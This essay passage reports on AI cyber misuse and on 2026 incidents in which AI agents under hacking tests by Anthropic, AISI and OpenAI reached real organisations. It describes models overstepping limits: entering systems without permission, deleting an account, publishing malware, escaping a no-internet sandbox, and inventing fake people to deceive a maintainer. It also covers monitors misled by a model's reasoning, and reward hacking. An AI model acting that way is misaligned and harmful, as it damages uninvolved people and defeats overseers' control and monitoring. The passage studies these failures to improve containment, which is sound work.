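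The provider has to notice the misuse first. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity, when an automated system prompted staff to investigate (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Staff closed accounts as they found them over the next ten days, so some could have remained open for more than three weeks.

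Congressman Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham answered that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, broken the attack into pieces that looked harmless, and deceived the model. His written testimony adds that the group ran the pieces through many accounts, which made the pattern harder to see.

Closing the accounts could not recover data the group had already taken. Anthropic also found signs that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Those teams could continue without Claude, so the victims still had to find and remove the intruders themselves. This is one reason Anthropic notified them.

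Attackers can also use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts and extortion. They stole AI access keys during several intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such requests appear to the provider to come from a legitimate customer, and blocking the key interrupts that customer's work. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google's analysts have found that hackers now deliberately target commercial AI models to steal credentials.

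### Attackers who run the model themselves

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. It needs no account, so its developer can't see or stop what people do with it. An attacker who uses one controls both the tools and the model.

This makes it puzzling that a Chinese state group used Claude at all. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected such a group to build something in-house, and suggested that it wanted Washington to notice. Graham's simpler explanation was that American models were the best available and that controls on chip exports had kept China from matching them. "Because CCP-sponsored operators had to use our systems," Graham wrote, Anthropic could detect and disrupt them. That explanation suits Anthropic's policy aims, but it fits the facts better than Saade's, since a group that wanted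 attention had little reason to work so hard to hide its traffic.

If Graham is right, closing the attackers' accounts worked because they had no equally good alternative. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, warned at the same hearing that American companies would lose control over safeguards once China's models caught up.

During 2026 attackers became less dependent on commercial providers. In February Google reported on Xanthorox, a criminal service whose makers claimed it had its own model. It relied on commercial models whose safeguards the makers had bypassed, along with open-source MCP servers, so the companies behind those models could still have cut it off. In September, according to Gizmodo, Google described a group aligned with China's interests that ran an open-source model inside its victims' cloud systems. The group used the victims' computing power and avoided the trail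 that a commercial model would have left. The fully automated attack that Google reported in November used both frontier models and models on the attackers' own machines. Closing the attackers' accounts might have weakened that attack without stopping it.

The framework has also become easier to get. In 2025 building it was the part that took the most human work, but free programs such as PentAGI now reproduce much of it. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the method it documented in the espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In those cases people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards, but it can count only the misuse it detects.

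Providers can therefore limit attackers only to the extent that hosted models are better than downloadable ones. Where a downloaded model is good enough, protection depends on the targets' own defences, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise in any case. Citing a 2025 Verizon report, Coates told the hearing that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and fully fixed only about 54% of them. For flaws that the US government lists as already in use by attackers, the median time to mass exploitation was five days.

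## Agents that reached real systems during security tests in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI each tested how well AI agents could hack. Some of the agents went outside the tests and targeted real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. In the 2025 cases, by contrast, the spies and the extortionist chose their victims and gave Claude the tools to attack them. The 2026 incidents bear on the access argument's fifth condition, that a model gets only the access someone gave it.

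AISI intended its agents to have internet access, but Anthropic's had it by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the remaining case. OpenAI was testing models without internet access, but they obtained it and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

| Tester | Internet access the tester meant to give | Internet access at the start | What the agents did |
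|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Open, by mistake | Entered the systems of real organisations |
| AISI | Open | Open | Targeted real people and organisations, with no known harm |
| OpenAI | None | None | Obtained internet access and entered Hugging Face's systems |

### How the tests worked

Anthropic and AISI used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester builds a simulated network, hides a piece of data, the flag, on one of its machines, and tells the agent to break in and retrieve it. The agent then works alone, sometimes for more than a day. Testers often switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model to hack, because they want to know the most it could do for an attacker. The models in these tests kept their safety training.

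An agent in a security test is told to break into machines on a simulated network. If it breaks into a machine outside that network, it has attacked someone who isn't part of the test. The agent therefore has to know where the simulation ends, unless something else stops it from reaching outside machines.

### Access given by mistake

OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21, 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a model had reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing the report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

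In each run, the agent was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. It actually had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The instructions set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did, so this rate doesn't measure how often a model that has internet access attacks other people's systems.

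The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. The fictional company in its exercise had nearly the same name as a real one, which the model found online and attacked. In all four runs it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. In the most aggressive run it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

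Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site. The site removed it within the hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. The model then got into a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks correctly showed the year as 2026.

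The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, also treated real systems as part of the exercise for most of its run. After breaking into one company's application, it concluded that the target was real and ended the attack.

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The models had been told they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as simulated. Anthropic was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

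If that judgement is right, the incidents resemble Amazon's misconfigured role in the Kiro outage. People did not know what access they had granted, so the second condition failed. But this explains only the internet connection. Nobody had given Claude a way into the organisations' systems, even by mistake, and in each case it found one using methods that Anthropic calls basic.

### Anthropic's second assessment

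In September Anthropic revised its view. It had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and it now thought it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when that could cause harm.

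Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, but rarely did so in the middle of its task. Researchers showed each result the model had received during its run, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled them that way only about 1% of the time.

The researchers also replayed the run from points just before a harmful action, changing the evidence Mythos 5 saw. At one such point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays. When the signs of a real system were stronger, that share rose to about 88%, but the share in which it acted against the target stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet reliably made it abandon its plan.

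Opus 4.7 responded more to whether it had permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of replays, and further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read material without changing anything. A direct message from the operator forbidding access cut the figure to zero.

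Anthropic now thinks the research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When the company replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, though it might have stopped later in others.

Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Mythos 5 still had the reminder in its context, whereas Summer Yue's inbox agent went wrong after its software had dropped her instruction.

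Anthropic's first search had missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could not finish the task. It tried to quit, but the command didn't work because the test was misconfigured. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

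A working way to quit might have prevented some of this. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then always quit within four turns of finding that its original target was gone.

### Access given on purpose

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that such access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

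In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The project's maintainer had to approve any change, so the agent invented several people to press for approval, but the maintainer refused. Shavit and colleagues had warned that an agent without permission to do something might persuade a person to do it instead. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent behaving in a sustained, potentially deceptive way towards a real person without being specifically instructed to.

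Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but they also had no specific instructions against it, or against using the open internet for anything other than downloads. AISI said it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the rules. This probably made some agents behave worse, but others behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

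On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned actions had begun on July 25, up to three days before anyone noticed. The monitoring that detected them was general-purpose and did not track the test itself.

AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. The institute gives much of the credit to people outside it, including the maintainer and a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. It also writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

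All seven models in the AISI runs had internet access, so the runs allow a comparison between models that Anthropic's incidents do not. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The numbers are small, and the faulty task description may not have affected every model equally. But the models had the same connection, so a difference this large probably reflects their abilities and conduct.

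AISI also acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The access stayed the same while the models improved. Whether access is narrow enough therefore depends partly on which model has it, and people who check only the list of permissions will miss a change in the model.

### What the tests say about ordinary products

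In these tests, people had told the models to hack and had switched off some of the usual safeguards, so the results may not apply much to a customer's coding assistant. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

The missing safeguards would also have helped. Anthropic concluded that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and that the automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked two. After its own incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that running its model with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

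All this is good evidence that ordinary users face a much smaller risk than the incidents alone suggest. It gives less support to the access argument, because the filters and checks judge what a model is doing, and OpenAI's hundredfold drop was in the model's behaviour. Such safeguards can fail for the same reason as the model. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

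The underlying behaviour also occurred outside hacking. Anthropic tested its models on simulated coding work, such as ordinary software engineering, that they could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox. It also rebuilt the capture-the-flag exercise so that the only solution was outside the permitted scope.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary in coding work |
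|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the table, did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.7. The rates are probably higher than in real use because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic warns against using the rates to rank the models precisely.

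The newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that would harm only fake systems is not dangerous if it can reliably recognise real ones, which Mythos 5 had failed to do. Models may also behave better when they recognise a safety test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of their training or their awareness of being evaluated. If awareness explains much of the improvement, the better behaviour may not carry over to real systems.

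Anthropic has some evidence that training matters. It made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on impossible tasks, rewarding it for accepting failure. Staff found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now says that leaving out this training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct. A company that connects a model to its own systems normally knows nothing about such training choices, though the safety of the connection may depend on them.

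### Whether isolation still holds

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI's agents never tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from the institute's other systems. Both sets of events are partly consistent with the argument that limited access limits harm, since the agents did or attempted damage through a connection that people had left open.

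OpenAI's incident is different because OpenAI had not given its models internet access. The access argument assumes that a model can act only through what people connect it to, and that assumption did not hold here. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now work around technical controls. One incident doesn't show how often this would happen, and a better-built barrier might have held, but whether a barrier is good enough now depends on the ability of the model it contains.

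If a model can get past a barrier, safety depends on whether it tries. None of Anthropic's released models attacked Hugging Face in a simplified simulation of OpenAI's incident, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs. The person granting access then has to judge both the model's ability and its conduct, whereas the access argument was appealing because it made that judgement unnecessary.

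AISI is responding by relying less on the model's conduct. "Good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries," it writes. The institute now requires a reason for granting internet access in each test, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Anthropic has introduced monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

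The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But legal experts question whether the AI Act, which exempts research, covers incidents that happened during tests.
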